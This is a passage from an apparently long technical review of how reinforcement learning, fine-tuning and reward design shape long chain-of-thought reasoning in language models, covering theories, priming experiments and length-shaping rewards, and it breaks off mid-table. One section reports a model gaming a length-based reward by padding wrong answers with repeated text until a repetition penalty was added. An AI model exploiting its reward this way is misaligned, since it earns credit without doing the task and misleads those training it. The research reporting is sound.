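Real models have more than two ways to solve a problem. In *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Li and Zou (2025) treated a response as a choice of reasoning pattern followed by an answer, with a fixed success rate for each pattern. They proved that RL converges to the most successful pattern, quickly if the base model already reasons well and slowly if it doesn't. SFT on good examples can speed up the slow case. In their experiments on arithmetic and competition problems, RL shifted models towards the more successful patterns, while the success rates of individual patterns sometimes barely changed.

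In October 2026 Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, extended this approach to models that learn both parts. The probability of a response is

π(z, y | x) = π_θ(z | x) · π_w(y | x, z)

where x is the problem, z the strategy and y the answer. RL adjusts θ, which governs the choice of strategy, and w, which governs how the model carries it out. The theory represents each problem by a fixed list of numbers, called its features. Training on one problem affects the choice of strategy on another to the extent that their features overlap.

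Their main theorem identifies which strategies the model still uses on a new problem after long training with a very small KL penalty. Each strategy's total is the sum of the new problem's overlaps with all the training problems on which that strategy is valid. The model uses only the strategies with the highest total, in the same relative proportions as in the base model.

Suppose a new problem overlaps equally with three training problems. Step-by-step work solves all three, but a shortcut solves only two. The model then stops using the shortcut on the new problem. If the new problem needs the shortcut, the model can no longer solve it. If either strategy would work, the model now writes a longer solution than necessary. This may partly explain why Tang and colleagues saw responses grow even on questions their model already answered perfectly, though nobody has tested that explanation.

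On the training problems themselves, the theory predicts less lengthening than the worked example does. If short and long solutions are both valid, RL preserves their relative probabilities under the base model. Without a KL penalty, it favors whichever was more common at the start, usually the short one. RL can also improve the model's execution of a valid short strategy, making a longer one unnecessary. That would fit Yin and colleagues' runs on Qwen3-4B, in which accuracy rose and response length hardly changed.

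Cheng and colleagues tested how RL on mathematics changed the solutions of Qwen3-14B-Base. They collected 16 responses to each of 240 questions from both the original model and the trained one, and a language model sorted the responses by strategy, such as exhaustive search or an analytic shortcut. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 before RL to 2.66 after, as we would expect if RL concentrates the model's responses on fewer strategies.

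However, 12.7% of the trained model's responses took a route that the base model had not used in its 16 attempts at the same question. Some of these routes may be new, but others may only have been rare in the base model, since a route it uses in 2% of responses has about a 72% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts.

The theory cannot settle whether real models learn new strategies during RL, because it assumes a fixed, finite library of strategies, each with some probability from the start, and lets RL change only their proportions. It also assumes fixed features, whereas training a real model changes which problems it treats as similar. Within these limits, Cheng and colleagues also use the theory to explain changes in repeated-sampling results and the shape of RL compute curves.

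### Deciding whether to try again

Strategy selection happens once per response, but a model that checks its work also has to decide when to stop. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, divide a response into attempts at an answer and decisions about whether to accept each attempt. Let s be the chance that an attempt is right, c the chance that the model stops after a right attempt, and w the chance that it tries again after a wrong one. If these chances are the same at every attempt, then

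accuracy = s·c / (1 − [s(1 − c) + (1 − s)w])

The expected number of attempts is 1 divided by the same denominator. For a model that is right on 20% of its attempts and always accepts a right answer, the formula gives:

| Chance of retrying after a wrong attempt | Accuracy | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 33% | 1.7 |
| 90% | 71% | 3.6 |

Rewarding correct answers can therefore lengthen responses by making the model better at rejecting wrong answers, even if its individual attempts don't improve. Of these theories, only this one describes checking directly. The formula is optimistic for real models because it treats attempts as independent, and a model that has misunderstood a problem may misunderstand it again.

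Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to multiply four-digit by five-digit numbers, and tested it on three-digit numbers times numbers of other lengths:

| Test problems | SFT with reflection | RL |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 5 digits | 94% | 92% |
| 3 × 6 digits | 49% | 90% |
| 3 × 7 digits | 4% | 72% |
| 3 × 9 digits | 0% | 34% |

On the harder problems, the model trained with RL still retried 40 to 60% of its wrong attempts, whereas the model trained with SFT almost always accepted its own. Both models accepted most of their right answers. The RL model's first attempts also stayed more accurate, so the decision to retry or accept explains only part of the gap between the models.

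Zhao and colleagues' explanation for the difference is less convincing. RL gives every part of a response the same advantage, while the KL penalty adds up over tokens and so falls mostly on the attempts, which are long. They argue that this leaves the short decisions freer to change. They say SFT behaves like a KL penalty with no reward to counter it. But the reward's effect on a long attempt also adds up over its tokens, so the penalty may not outweigh it there. Their comparison includes only one RL model and does not vary the penalty. Yu and colleagues dropped the penalty and still reported that reflection emerged.

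Kang and colleagues' finding that RL mostly improved first answers is also evidence against this, though they used ordinary mathematics benchmarks and models that had already learned long CoT. RL may improve decisions mainly when a model's first attempts are unreliable, as they were on unfamiliar multiplication problems.

### An optimal length

If longer solutions were always better, RL would lengthen responses until they reached the limit. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, argue that accuracy instead rises and then falls with length. Dividing a problem into more steps makes each step easier, but it also gives the model more chances to make a mistake. Their simplest version gives the accuracy of a solution with N steps as

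A(N) = α[(1 − T/C)(1 − T/(NM))]^N

where T is the number of operations the problem needs, M measures the model's ability, and α and C are constants. The first factor is the chance of setting up a step correctly and the second is the chance of then calculating it correctly.

For a problem with 24 additions, a model with M = 48, a 1% chance of setting up each step wrongly, and α = 1, one step gives an accuracy of about 50%, four steps give 56%, and 24 steps give 47%. The optimum rises from four steps to six if the number of additions doubles, and falls to two if the model's ability doubles instead.

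Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen2.5 models on hard MATH problems. Accuracy peaked at 14 steps for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and at 4 steps for the 72-billion-parameter model, and the best length was longer for harder problems. They tested each model on 30 questions, with 60 solutions to each. Choosing the best length after seeing the results exaggerates its advantage, but would not by itself produce a steady trend with model size.

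*Critical Thinking* (2025) also reports a length at which accuracy peaks, across ten reasoning tasks and various models. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) presents a different theory, which also predicts that the optimal length falls as models become larger and more capable. However, its hardest group of AIME problems showed no clear optimum.

RL should move a model towards its optimal reasoning length, whether it starts above or below it. Wu and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on solutions of five different lengths to problems with 24 additions, then applied RL. The five-step solutions, which were the most accurate at 96%, became increasingly common. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on programming problems also shortened its responses as accuracy rose. Wu and colleagues called this a bias towards simplicity in their preprint, but in the conference version (Wu,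 Wang and colleagues, 2026) they say that RL calibrates length. That fits the theory better, because a model that starts below its optimum should write more.

Their proof shows that RL reaches the optimum, but gives little indication of how long that takes. The force on a length is its current probability multiplied by the difference between its success rate and the model's average. In the worked example, the force on long solutions is about 0.03 when they make up 5% of responses, and less than 0.000001 when they make up one in a million. A rare but better length can therefore remain rare for a very long time, even with perfect measurements of the reward.

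The theory also assumes that a single wrong step makes the final answer wrong. Long CoT, by definition, includes finding and repairing errors. When a model does this well, each additional step lowers accuracy less, so its optimal chain should be longer than the formula implies. Wu and colleagues do not model this benefit, because they treat checking and backtracking as just another way to divide up a problem.

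### Predictions for real models

Reweighting predicts whether responses get longer or shorter during RL from two quantities that researchers can measure beforehand: how often the base model writes long solutions to the training problems, and how much more often those solutions are correct than short ones to the same problem. Researchers could measure both by sampling a base model such as Mistral-Small-24B a few hundred times per problem, which would take a small fraction of the compute needed for the RL run.

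Reweighting may shorten the responses of models that already reason at length. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared several responses to the same question from such models. On mathematics, the shortest were on average 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points more accurate than randomly chosen ones, while the longest were less accurate. The longest may do worse only because a model writes more when it is struggling, but GRPO penalizes long, wrong responses whatever the reason for their length. If responses keep growing even though shorter ones are more accurate, something other than reweighting must be responsible, such as a loss that favors length.

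Reweighting also can't raise the average length above that of the longest kind of solution the model already produces, which is 4,000 tokens in the worked example. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses kept getting longer over 10,400 steps, and the Llama model's kept getting longer after its accuracy had passed that of the model fine-tuned with every chain of thought. Either these base models already had some probability of writing responses that long, or RL taught them to extend their reasoning in ways that reweighting a fixed set of strategies cannot.

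The arithmetic also suggests how pretraining and RL compute trade off. If each round multiplies a habit's odds by 4.5, a habit that occurs once in a million responses needs only about five more rounds to become common than one that occurs once in a thousand. But finding one correct example of the rarer habit takes about 1.1 million responses, compared with 1,100 for the other. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's entire run generated about 5.3 million responses, so it would have produced roughly five such examples if the habit had stayed at one in a million. If pretraining or SFT makes the habit a thousand times more common, RL needs a thousandth as many samples to find it.

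## Experiments on what the model learns before RL

If RL can only reinforce habits that already occur in a model's responses, adding a habit before RL should change the results of the same RL run. Several groups have tested this since early 2025 by giving copies of one base model different extra training and then applying the same RL to each copy. Comparing two copies of Llama that differ only in a few million tokens of training can isolate a cause, which is hard to do by comparing Llama with Qwen because they differ in many ways.

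### Four habits on the Countdown game

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, compared Qwen2.5-3B with Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a game where the player combines a few numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Given 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low accuracy and were trained with PPO for 250 steps. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate, and it finished at about 60% accuracy, compared with about 30% for Llama.

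GPT-4o-mini then labeled the responses for verification, backtracking, subgoal setting and backward chaining, which here means working backward from the target to the available numbers.

Before RL, Qwen showed all four behaviors much more often than Llama. During RL, Qwen verified and backtracked more as its accuracy rose, while Llama rarely did either throughout. The larger Llama-3.1-70B also seldom backtracked.

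To find out whether the behaviors caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Llama on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, had written to show particular behaviors. They call this priming. In a separate experiment, they continued Llama's pretraining on mathematical web pages. All the copies then went through the same RL:

| Llama's extra training before RL | Accuracy on Countdown after RL |
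|---|---|
| None | about 30% |
| Solutions with an empty chain of thought | 30 to 35% |
| Placeholder tokens as long as real reasoning | 30 to 35% |
| Solutions with backtracking and other behaviors | similar to Qwen or better |
| The same behaviors, but wrong answers | the same as with right answers |
| Web pages rich in the four behaviors | similar to Qwen |
| Web pages with few of the behaviors | limited improvement |

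The placeholder result rules out the idea that Llama only needed to get used to writing more tokens. But placeholder tokens contain no reasoning, so the control does not rule out the possibility that any coherent working would have helped.

The web pages provide a better control. Gandhi and colleagues used Qwen2.5-32B to sort OpenWebMath pages by whether they contained the behaviors, then to rewrite both groups as a question, a line of thought and an answer. Each set had 8.3 million tokens. Because Qwen rewrote both sets, its writing style can't explain the difference in results, but pages that contain checks and false starts may also discuss harder mathematics. One pass over 8.3 million tokens takes about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ operations for the model being trained, less than a thousandth of the compute in Yeo and colleagues' largest SFT run. A very small amount of the right kind of training can therefore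 determine whether RL works.

The result with wrong answers is less surprising given that a failed Countdown solution can consist entirely of sound steps. For example, "8 × 35 is 280, which is too high" is a correct check whether or not the search reaches the target. The experiment shows that a model can learn to search from unsuccessful examples, but not that training on faulty reasoning works as well as training on sound reasoning.

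During RL, the copy primed with all four behaviors came to use backtracking and verification more often, and subgoal setting and backward chaining less often. Those last two behaviors persisted when Gandhi and colleagues had paired them only with backtracking. Every primed set included backtracking, so the experiment did not test whether verification alone would have been enough.

Late in training, Qwen also stopped writing comments on its attempts and just tried one combination after another until it found the answer, so its checking was no longer explicit in the text.

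### Mid-training Llama on mathematics

Countdown needs a lot of trial and error, which may make backtracking unusually valuable. *OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studied the same two base models on mathematics problems, using GRPO without a KL penalty. Qwen's correct responses grew steadily longer. Llama's accuracy hardly improved, and its responses grew to the 4,096-token limit only because the model stated an answer immediately and then repeated itself until it was cut off.

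Llama may have struggled partly because its training problems were too hard. Wang and colleagues trained it on the harder MATH set, which Zeng and colleagues had used for most of their Qwen models. Zeng and colleagues trained their own, larger Llama on the easy set, and it improved without collapsing.

Wang and colleagues then mid-trained copies of Llama-3.2-3B on 20 billion tokens each and repeated the RL. Mid-training on MegaMath-Web-Pro, a corpus of mathematical web pages, led to large gains after RL, but FineMath-4plus, another such corpus, led to small gains and left the model just as prone to repetition. The researchers attribute the difference to data quality, but the two corpora differ in too many ways to say which property was responsible.

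Next, Wang and colleagues replaced a tenth of the web text with worked problems. After RL, the model trained on short solutions did no better than the one trained on web text alone. Long CoT from DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy substantially, but RL became unstable, with sudden jumps in response length and drops in accuracy. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the model that had seen long CoT also had a response limit of 8,192 tokens during RL, twice that of the others. When they added 1% of instruction-following data to the mixture, short solutions also began to help after about 200 RL steps. A more detailed prompt and a gradually rising response limit eventually stabilized RL after long CoT.

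They also tested the amount of mid-training by applying RL to three checkpoints of a single run:

| Tokens of mid-training | Accuracy before RL | Accuracy after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | lowest | lowest |
| 70 billion | about the same as at 100 billion | higher than at 20 billion |
| 100 billion | about the same as at 70 billion | highest |

This is direct evidence that more compute before RL improves the result of RL, even when the base model's benchmark scores no longer differ. However, the learning rate fell during the run, as is usual, and only the last checkpoint was trained through the full decline. Some of its advantage may come from that rather than from the extra 30 billion tokens.

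For their final models, the researchers trained Llama on 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical web pages, then trained three versions on another 20 billion tokens, with long CoT, short solutions or both. Before RL, the 3-billion-parameter version with long CoT averaged 23.5% on four benchmarks, compared with 25.5% for the short version and 27.3% for the mixed one. After RL, it scored higher than both and about level with Qwen2.5-3B, so the version with the best scores before RL was not the best one to train with RL.

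At 1 billion parameters, the version with long CoT stayed slightly behind after RL. The benefit of long CoT may therefore depend on model size, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Wang and colleagues also mid-trained an 8-billion-parameter model but reported no RL on it.

Training the 3-billion-parameter model on the 220 billion tokens took about 4 × 10²¹ operations, some 26,000 times as many as one pass over the web pages in the Countdown experiment. Matching Qwen on a single game is much easier than matching it across mathematics. In both cases the extra training let Llama catch up with Qwen, so nothing about Llama's size or design prevented it from learning well from RL. However, the version with long CoT had learned to write it by imitation, and RL amplified that habit. Wang and colleagues did not count checks or backtracking in its responses.

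### Synthetic problems with every stage controlled

Llama's original pretraining data are unknown in all of these experiments. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) removed this uncertainty in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by pretraining 100-million-parameter models from scratch on 10 billion tokens of generated word problems. Each problem starts as a network of quantities that depend on one another, and the number of arithmetic operations in the network sets the problem's difficulty. A template turns the network into a story, such as one about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. The same calculation can appear in either setting, so the researchers can vary difficulty and subject separately.

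A response counted as correct only if every step and the final answer matched the network, so a model could not get credit for a lucky guess.

One experiment tested how much a model must know about a subject before RL can build on it. During pretraining, the models saw problems with 2 to 20 operations in one setting but only the simplest problems, with 2 operations, in another. The share of these simple problems varied between models. All of them then received the same RL, on problems of every difficulty from both settings:

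| Share of pretraining from the second setting | Result of RL in that setting |
|---|---|
| 0% or 0.1% | little or no transfer |
| 1% or more | transfer even to problems with 20 operations |

The models that succeeded had never seen a long solution in the second setting during pretraining. They had learned long calculations elsewhere and needed only basic familiarity with the second setting to apply them there. RL did not make up for missing familiarity, even though half the RL problems came from that setting.

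In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave every model the same pretraining, on problems with 2 to 10 operations, and varied the RL problems. They found that the usefulness of RL problems depends on what pretraining covered. On problems like those in pretraining, RL raised accuracy on single attempts but never pass@128. On harder problems, RL raised pass@128 by up to 42 points when it used problems with 11 to 14 operations, slightly beyond the pretraining range. Training on problems with 17 to 20 operations did not produce these gains.

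Mid-training also helped. With the same total compute, a model that had some mid-training before RL did 10.8% better on the hardest problems than a model that had only RL. In this setup, mid-training used ordinary next-token prediction on worked problems close to those in the RL stage, so the model trained on complete solutions before it had to produce its own.

These are the cleanest causal results on pretraining, but they concern a different kind of long reasoning, in which solutions are longer because the problems require more operations. A correct solution can work straight through those operations, and Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether their models checked or backtracked. Their result about the 1% share is also specific to these templates, and there is no reason to expect the same threshold for a habit such as verification in a large model.

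### Fine-tuning on long and short chains of thought

SFT is a quicker way to change a model before RL. Yeo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on correct solutions to the 7,500 MATH training problems. The long solutions came from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, and the short ones from the larger Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct. They enlarged the training sets by sampling more solutions per problem, up to 256.

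| | Long CoT | Short CoT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 500 MATH problems after SFT | over 70% at 3.5 billion tokens, still rising | below 55%, nearly flat |
| Further gain from RL | over 3 points | almost none |

For short CoT, increasing the SFT data from about 0.25 billion to 1.5 billion tokens added only about 3 points, whereas more SFT compute kept improving results with long CoT. RL used length shaping, so the gain it produced after SFT on long CoT is not evidence of emergence.

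Some long CoT worked better than others. Yeo and colleagues also built long solutions by hand-designed rules, prompting one model to clarify, decompose and solve a problem step by step while a stronger model, OpenAI's o1-mini, wrote the reflections. They compared about 200,000 training examples of each kind:

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
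| Assembled solutions, SFT | 48.2% | 2.9% | 21.0% | 18.1% |
| Assembled solutions, SFT and RL | 52.4% | 2.7% | 21.0% | 19.2% |
| QwQ solutions, SFT | 54.1% | 3.5% | 21.8% | 32.0% |
| QwQ solutions, SFT and RL | 59.4% | 4.0% | 25.2% | 34.6% |

Yeo and colleagues conclude that RL significantly improves a model trained on QwQ's solutions but not one trained on assembled solutions. That holds on TheoremQA, whose questions require applying a theorem. On MATH, however, RL added 4.2 points to the model trained on assembled solutions, close to the 5.3 points it added to the one trained on QwQ's. The two sets of solutions also came from different models, so the advantage of QwQ's may reflect better mathematics as well as a more natural pattern of reasoning.

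More varied problems also helped. When half of the SFT data came from QwQ's answers to a broad collection of web questions instead of MATH problems, average accuracy after RL rose from 30.8% to 32.1%, mainly because of gains on MMLU-Pro.

Yeo and colleagues also compared SFT followed by RL with zero RL on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model that had failed to develop long CoT. The average over the same four benchmarks was 49.7% with SFT first and 41.0% without it. The comparison supports only a limited conclusion, because SFT alone had already reached 47.3% and RL added only 2.4 points. MMLU-Pro also accounts for 5.2 points of the 8.7-point gap between the final averages. On the other three benchmarks, the model trained with SFT first scored 8.5, 3.6 and 1.9 points higher.

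The RL also differed. The model with SFT had length shaping and a longer context. Yeo and colleagues also tested it with random sampling, but tested the zero-RL model with greedy decoding. RL with an ordinary correctness reward collapsed after SFT, so they did not report a version with matching rewards. The result shows that the whole procedure works better than zero RL on this model, but not how much of the advantage came from a better start for RL.

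Zeng and colleagues found that SFT before RL can harm the final result. They fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on about 15,000 short solutions for 100 or 500 steps, then applied their usual RL. Both versions began RL well ahead of the base model, but the base model overtook them and ended with higher accuracy and longer responses. After 100 steps of SFT, checking, backtracking and enumeration reached lower levels during RL than without SFT. After 500 steps, checking and enumeration declined late in training. General SFT data unrelated to mathematics had much the same effect.

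The difference between short and long solutions probably explains most of the conflict. Training on short solutions left little for RL to improve in Llama-3.1-8B, suppressed checking in Mistral-Small-24B and, without instruction data, added no benefit to Llama-3.2-3B's mid-training. Long CoT helped in both Llama models, and Zeng and colleagues suggest it as a possible remedy. But nobody has fine-tuned copies of one base model on long solutions, short solutions and no solutions, and then given them identical RL. Mistral-Small-24B would be the natural choice for this experiment because it is known to develop checking without any SFT.

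It is also unclear whether SFT on short solutions limits how far RL can improve the model or only delays the improvement. In the worked example above, RL multiplied the odds of a long solution by 4.5 in each round. If SFT cut the initial share of long solutions from 5% to 0.05%, the model would need about three extra rounds to get back to 5%, provided it still sampled some long solutions. A model that looks worse at the end of a fixed-length run may therefore only need more training.

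### A seeded "wait" that RL removed

A habit present before RL can also disappear. Kou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct solutions with sentences that opened with "Wait," and then trained it with GRPO for 400 steps:

| | After fine-tuning | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| "Wait" per 1,000 tokens | 7.52 | 0 |
| Accuracy on MATH problems | 41.0% | 77.6% |
| Average response in tokens | 2,466 | 767 |

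The word did not appear at all in about 3 million tokens after RL. A likely cause is the response limit of 3,072 tokens, which initially cut off 48% of responses. Those responses received no reward, so RL favored shorter ones, which may have contained fewer reflections.

Kou and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a limit of 8,192 tokens. The limit still cut off 23% of responses at first, so they looked only at those that finished. Among these, the frequency of "wait" fell from 7.45 per 1,000 tokens to less than 0.01, while overall accuracy rose from 43.9% to 68.2%. Length can't be the main reason for a fall that large. They conclude that RL penalized the word itself.

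They also replaced "Wait," with the neutral "Next," in the fine-tuning data. With the original limit, RL again removed most of the habit, keeping about 12% of the uses of "Next,". With the longer limit, the "Next," version reached 66.6% accuracy, close to the 68.2% of the "Wait," version, so the choice of word made little difference.

How often a word appears doesn't measure how many checks the model made, but the average response in the original run shrank by more than two thirds, so much of the long reasoning must have disappeared along with the word. Training a model to imitate long CoT before RL therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will keep using it.

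The contrast with the Countdown experiment suggests that a seeded habit survives if it helps the model earn rewards on the RL problems. Backtracking is nearly essential in a game of trial and error, whereas a model specialized in mathematics can often solve a MATH problem directly. The amount of fine-tuning may also matter, since the released models that Kou and colleagues audited usually kept the word through RL after much more training on long CoT. No experiment has varied both the task and the amount of fine-tuning.

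### Room for long responses

To benefit from long reasoning, a model also has to keep track of what it has written. In *Longer Context, Deeper Thinking*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this by changing how well models handle long texts, then applying supervised fine-tuning to them all with the same solutions from DeepSeek-R1. They changed a constant in the way a model encodes word positions, or blended its parameters with those of a long-context model, although they describe the work as a study of long-context pretraining. They did not use RL.

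They measured long-context ability by hiding a fact in a text of 32,000 tokens and asking the model to retrieve it. The results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 500 MATH problems, averaged over SFT on shorter and longer solutions, were:

| Position constant multiplied by | Retrieval score | Accuracy before SFT | Accuracy after SFT | Tokens per response after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 24.4% | 54.8% | 12,089 |
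| 4 | 3.75 | 20.4% | 57.0% | 9,498 |
| 16 | 77.05 | 17.3% | 59.4% | 9,059 |
| 64 | 35.00 | 14.2% | 57.8% | 9,092 |

Accuracy after SFT was highest where retrieval was best, even though the change had made the model worse at mathematics before SFT. The improvement therefore can't come from better mathematical ability before SFT. About half of it appeared at a factor of 4, where retrieval at 32,000 tokens was still very poor. At that factor the model could use about 21,000 tokens, more than the longest fine-tuning solutions contained, and this may have mattered most.

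Better context handling made Llama's responses shorter, probably because fewer of them repeated endlessly or misquoted earlier expressions. Yang and colleagues had often seen these problems in failed responses.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct could originally handle only 4,000 tokens. After SFT on the longer solutions, it wrote an average of 2,147 tokens per MATH problem with its original context and 5,789 with an extended one. Its accuracy on AIME problems, averaged over both kinds of SFT, rose from 15.0% to 26.7% with the extended context. These results support Zeng and colleagues' suggestion that a short context helped keep Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses from growing during RL. They don't prove it, because Zeng and colleagues trained the base model with RL, and a model that can learn to write long responses by imitation might not discover them by itself.

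### Established causes and the sizes tested

Each ingredient below changed the result of later training while the researchers held that training fixed, or nearly so:

| Ingredient | Model size | Later training | What it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of backtracking and checking | 3 billion | RL on Countdown | accuracy and reasoning behavior |
| Better mathematical web text | 3 billion | RL on mathematics | accuracy and stability |
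| Long CoT instead of short in SFT | 8 billion | RL on mathematics | accuracy |
| Short solutions in SFT | 24 billion | RL on mathematics | lower accuracy, less checking, shorter responses |
| Basic knowledge of a subject | 0.1 billion | RL on synthetic problems | transfer to harder problems |
| Longer usable context | 7 to 14 billion | SFT only | accuracy |

Only the Countdown priming and Mistral experiments measured checking and backtracking as well as accuracy, so the causal evidence on long CoT in the full sense comes from models with 3 and 24 billion parameters. Long CoT in mid-training is probably another cause at 3 billion parameters, though the unequal response limits are the main reason for doubt. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on a model the size of DeepSeek-V3-Base.

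The RL runs were also short. Gandhi and colleagues stopped after 250 steps and Wang and colleagues ran up to about 400, compared with 10,400 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The unprimed Llama models failed in these runs. With far more RL, they might have developed the missing habits on their own, or they might have kept repeating themselves up to the response limit.

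## Experiments on the reward and the loss

A model that already writes long CoT may not keep it to a useful length. Yeo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on long CoT, then trained both with PPO and a reward of 1 for each correct answer. Responses grew until many hit the limit of 16,384 tokens, which included the prompt. Accuracy on the training problems then fell, at one point almost to zero, as the limit cut responses off. Llama's response length also fluctuated more than Qwen's.

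This reward does not explicitly include length. Responses may have grown longer because longer answers were right more often, because of a side effect of how the loss treats long responses, or both. Researchers have tried to separate these causes by changing the reward or the loss while keeping the model and the problems the same.

### A reward that depends on length

Yeo and colleagues stabilized training with length shaping. Their reward follows three rules:

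- A correct answer earns more than a wrong one.
- A short correct answer earns more than a long correct one, which discourages wasted tokens.
- A long wrong answer earns more than a short wrong one, which encourages the model to keep working when it is likely to be wrong.

For a response of L tokens and a limit of L_max, the reward follows a cosine curve:

R(L) = r_L + ½(r_0 − r_L)(1 + cos(πL/L_max))

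Here r_0 is the reward at length zero and r_L is the reward just below the limit. (The preprint's printed formula swaps these two values; this version follows its definitions.) For correct answers the reward falls from 2 to 1 as length increases, and for wrong answers it rises from −10 to 0. A response that reaches the limit gets −10. Leaving 2,048 tokens for the prompt, the limit is 14,336 tokens, which gives these rewards:

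| Tokens in the response | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy needed to expect more than 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,584 | +1.85 | −8.54 | 82% |
| 7,168 | +1.50 | −5.00 | 77% |
| 10,752 | +1.15 | −1.46 | 56% |
| just under 14,336 | +1.00 | 0 | almost any |
| 14,336 | −10 | −10 | impossible |

For a model that is right 70% of the time, the expected reward is negative if it answers after 3,584 tokens but positive if it answers after 10,752. Yeo and colleagues call this a kind of trained risk aversion. In a further test, they raised the reward for correct answers from 5–6 to 9–10. This lowered the accuracy needed at 3,584 tokens from 59% to 46%, and responses became shorter.

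In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine reward kept response length and training accuracy much steadier than the plain reward had, and benchmark scores improved.

When Yeo and colleagues reversed the second rule, response length rose sharply. The reward for a correct answer now increased from 0 to 10 with length, and wrong answers always earned 0. A correct answer earned 1.46 at 3,584 tokens and 5 at 7,168, so a model that was right 90% of the time at the shorter length would earn more on average by writing twice as much, even if its accuracy fell to 27%. The trained model became less able to stop before the length limit and scored lower on benchmarks.

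### Earning reward through repetition

The standard cosine reward also had a loophole. In a run of about 960,000 responses, the model began to lengthen its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself. It also wrote "alternatively" less often, which Yeo and colleagues took as a sign that it was exploring fewer approaches.

In the table, padding a wrong answer from 3,584 to 10,752 tokens raises its reward by 7.1 points, about two thirds of the 10.4 points gained by getting the answer right at the original length. The reward therefore gives the model an incentive to lengthen answers even when they stay wrong.

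To keep the model from padding wrong answers with repeated text, Yeo and colleagues added a penalty of 0.05 for every token in any run of 40 tokens that had already appeared in the response. Repeating 200 tokens therefore loses 10 points, the most the model could gain by padding a wrong answer. With the penalty, responses were shorter and benchmark scores higher. The penalty had to be stronger when training accuracy was low, because the cosine reward then pushed the model harder toward long responses.

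### How far back the credit reaches

PPO can give less credit to tokens that come long before a reward. With a discount factor γ, a token l positions earlier receives γ^l of the reward. Yeo and colleagues applied separate discounts to the reward for correctness and the penalty for repetition, again in Llama-3.1-8B:

| Correctness discount | Repetition discount | MATH | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
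| (before RL) | (before RL) | 50.4% | 3.5% | 20.6% |
| 1 | 1 | 55.7% | 5.0% | 25.7% |
| 1 | 0.999 | 58.0% | 4.6% | 26.0% |
| 1 | 0.99 | 57.8% | 3.8% | 24.5% |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 53.5% | 2.1% | 19.5% |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 55.2% | 1.7% | 18.5% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 47.9% | 0.2% | 15.6% |

A mild discount on the repetition penalty helped slightly on MATH and TheoremQA, probably because it concentrates the penalty near the repeated tokens. Discounting the correctness reward did a lot of harm. With a discount factor of 0.999, a step 5,000 tokens before the end receives 0.7% of the credit for a correct answer, and with 0.99, a step 460 tokens before the end receives about 1%. The early steps of a long solution therefore receive almost no credit, even if the answer depends on them.

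Lowering the correctness discount also made the model write "alternatively" more often and give up on each approach sooner. With the discount at 0.99, the model was less accurate than before RL, so switching approaches more often can accompany worse reasoning.

### Dividing by response length

Length can also affect training less visibly, through the loss. GRPO as first published divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens. Liu and colleagues argue that this favors short answers among the correct ones and long answers among the wrong ones, because it spreads the penalty for a long wrong answer over more tokens. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead. It also omits the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, a step that gives extra weight to questions the model almost always or almost never solves.

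"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training: A Critical Perspective" compared the GRPO and Dr. GRPO losses on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Under both, responses grew longer as the reward rose. With GRPO, they kept growing after the reward had begun to level off, but with Dr. GRPO they did not. Dr. GRPO also produced much shorter wrong answers to benchmark problems, at similar accuracy. In a Llama-3.2-3B model with extra mathematical pretraining, length and accuracy rose together under GRPO, which could be mistaken for the emergence of long chain-of-thought reasoning. Dr. GRPO removed much of the growth in length.

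Liu and colleagues found the same division in all five open PPO implementations they examined. One of them was OpenRLHF, the software that Yeo and colleagues used, so the division may have contributed to the instability in their runs.

The Ring experiments seem to contradict this. In the 104-billion-parameter model, dividing the loss by response length kept responses about the same length, while the token-level loss made them grow. Yet Ring's token-level loss handles length the same way as Dr. GRPO, which restrained growth in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

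An example helps to reconcile the results. Suppose a group has two correct responses, one of 200 tokens and one of 800, and two wrong responses of the same lengths. The advantages are +1 for the correct responses and −1 for the wrong ones. The table shows the weight of each token and each whole response, with token weights in thousandths. The token-level loss here averages over all 2,000 tokens in the group.

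| Response | Per token, divided by length | Whole response, divided by length | Per token, token-level | Whole response, token-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 200 tokens | +1.25 | +0.25 | +0.50 | +0.10 |
| Correct, 800 tokens | +0.31 | +0.25 | +0.50 | +0.40 |
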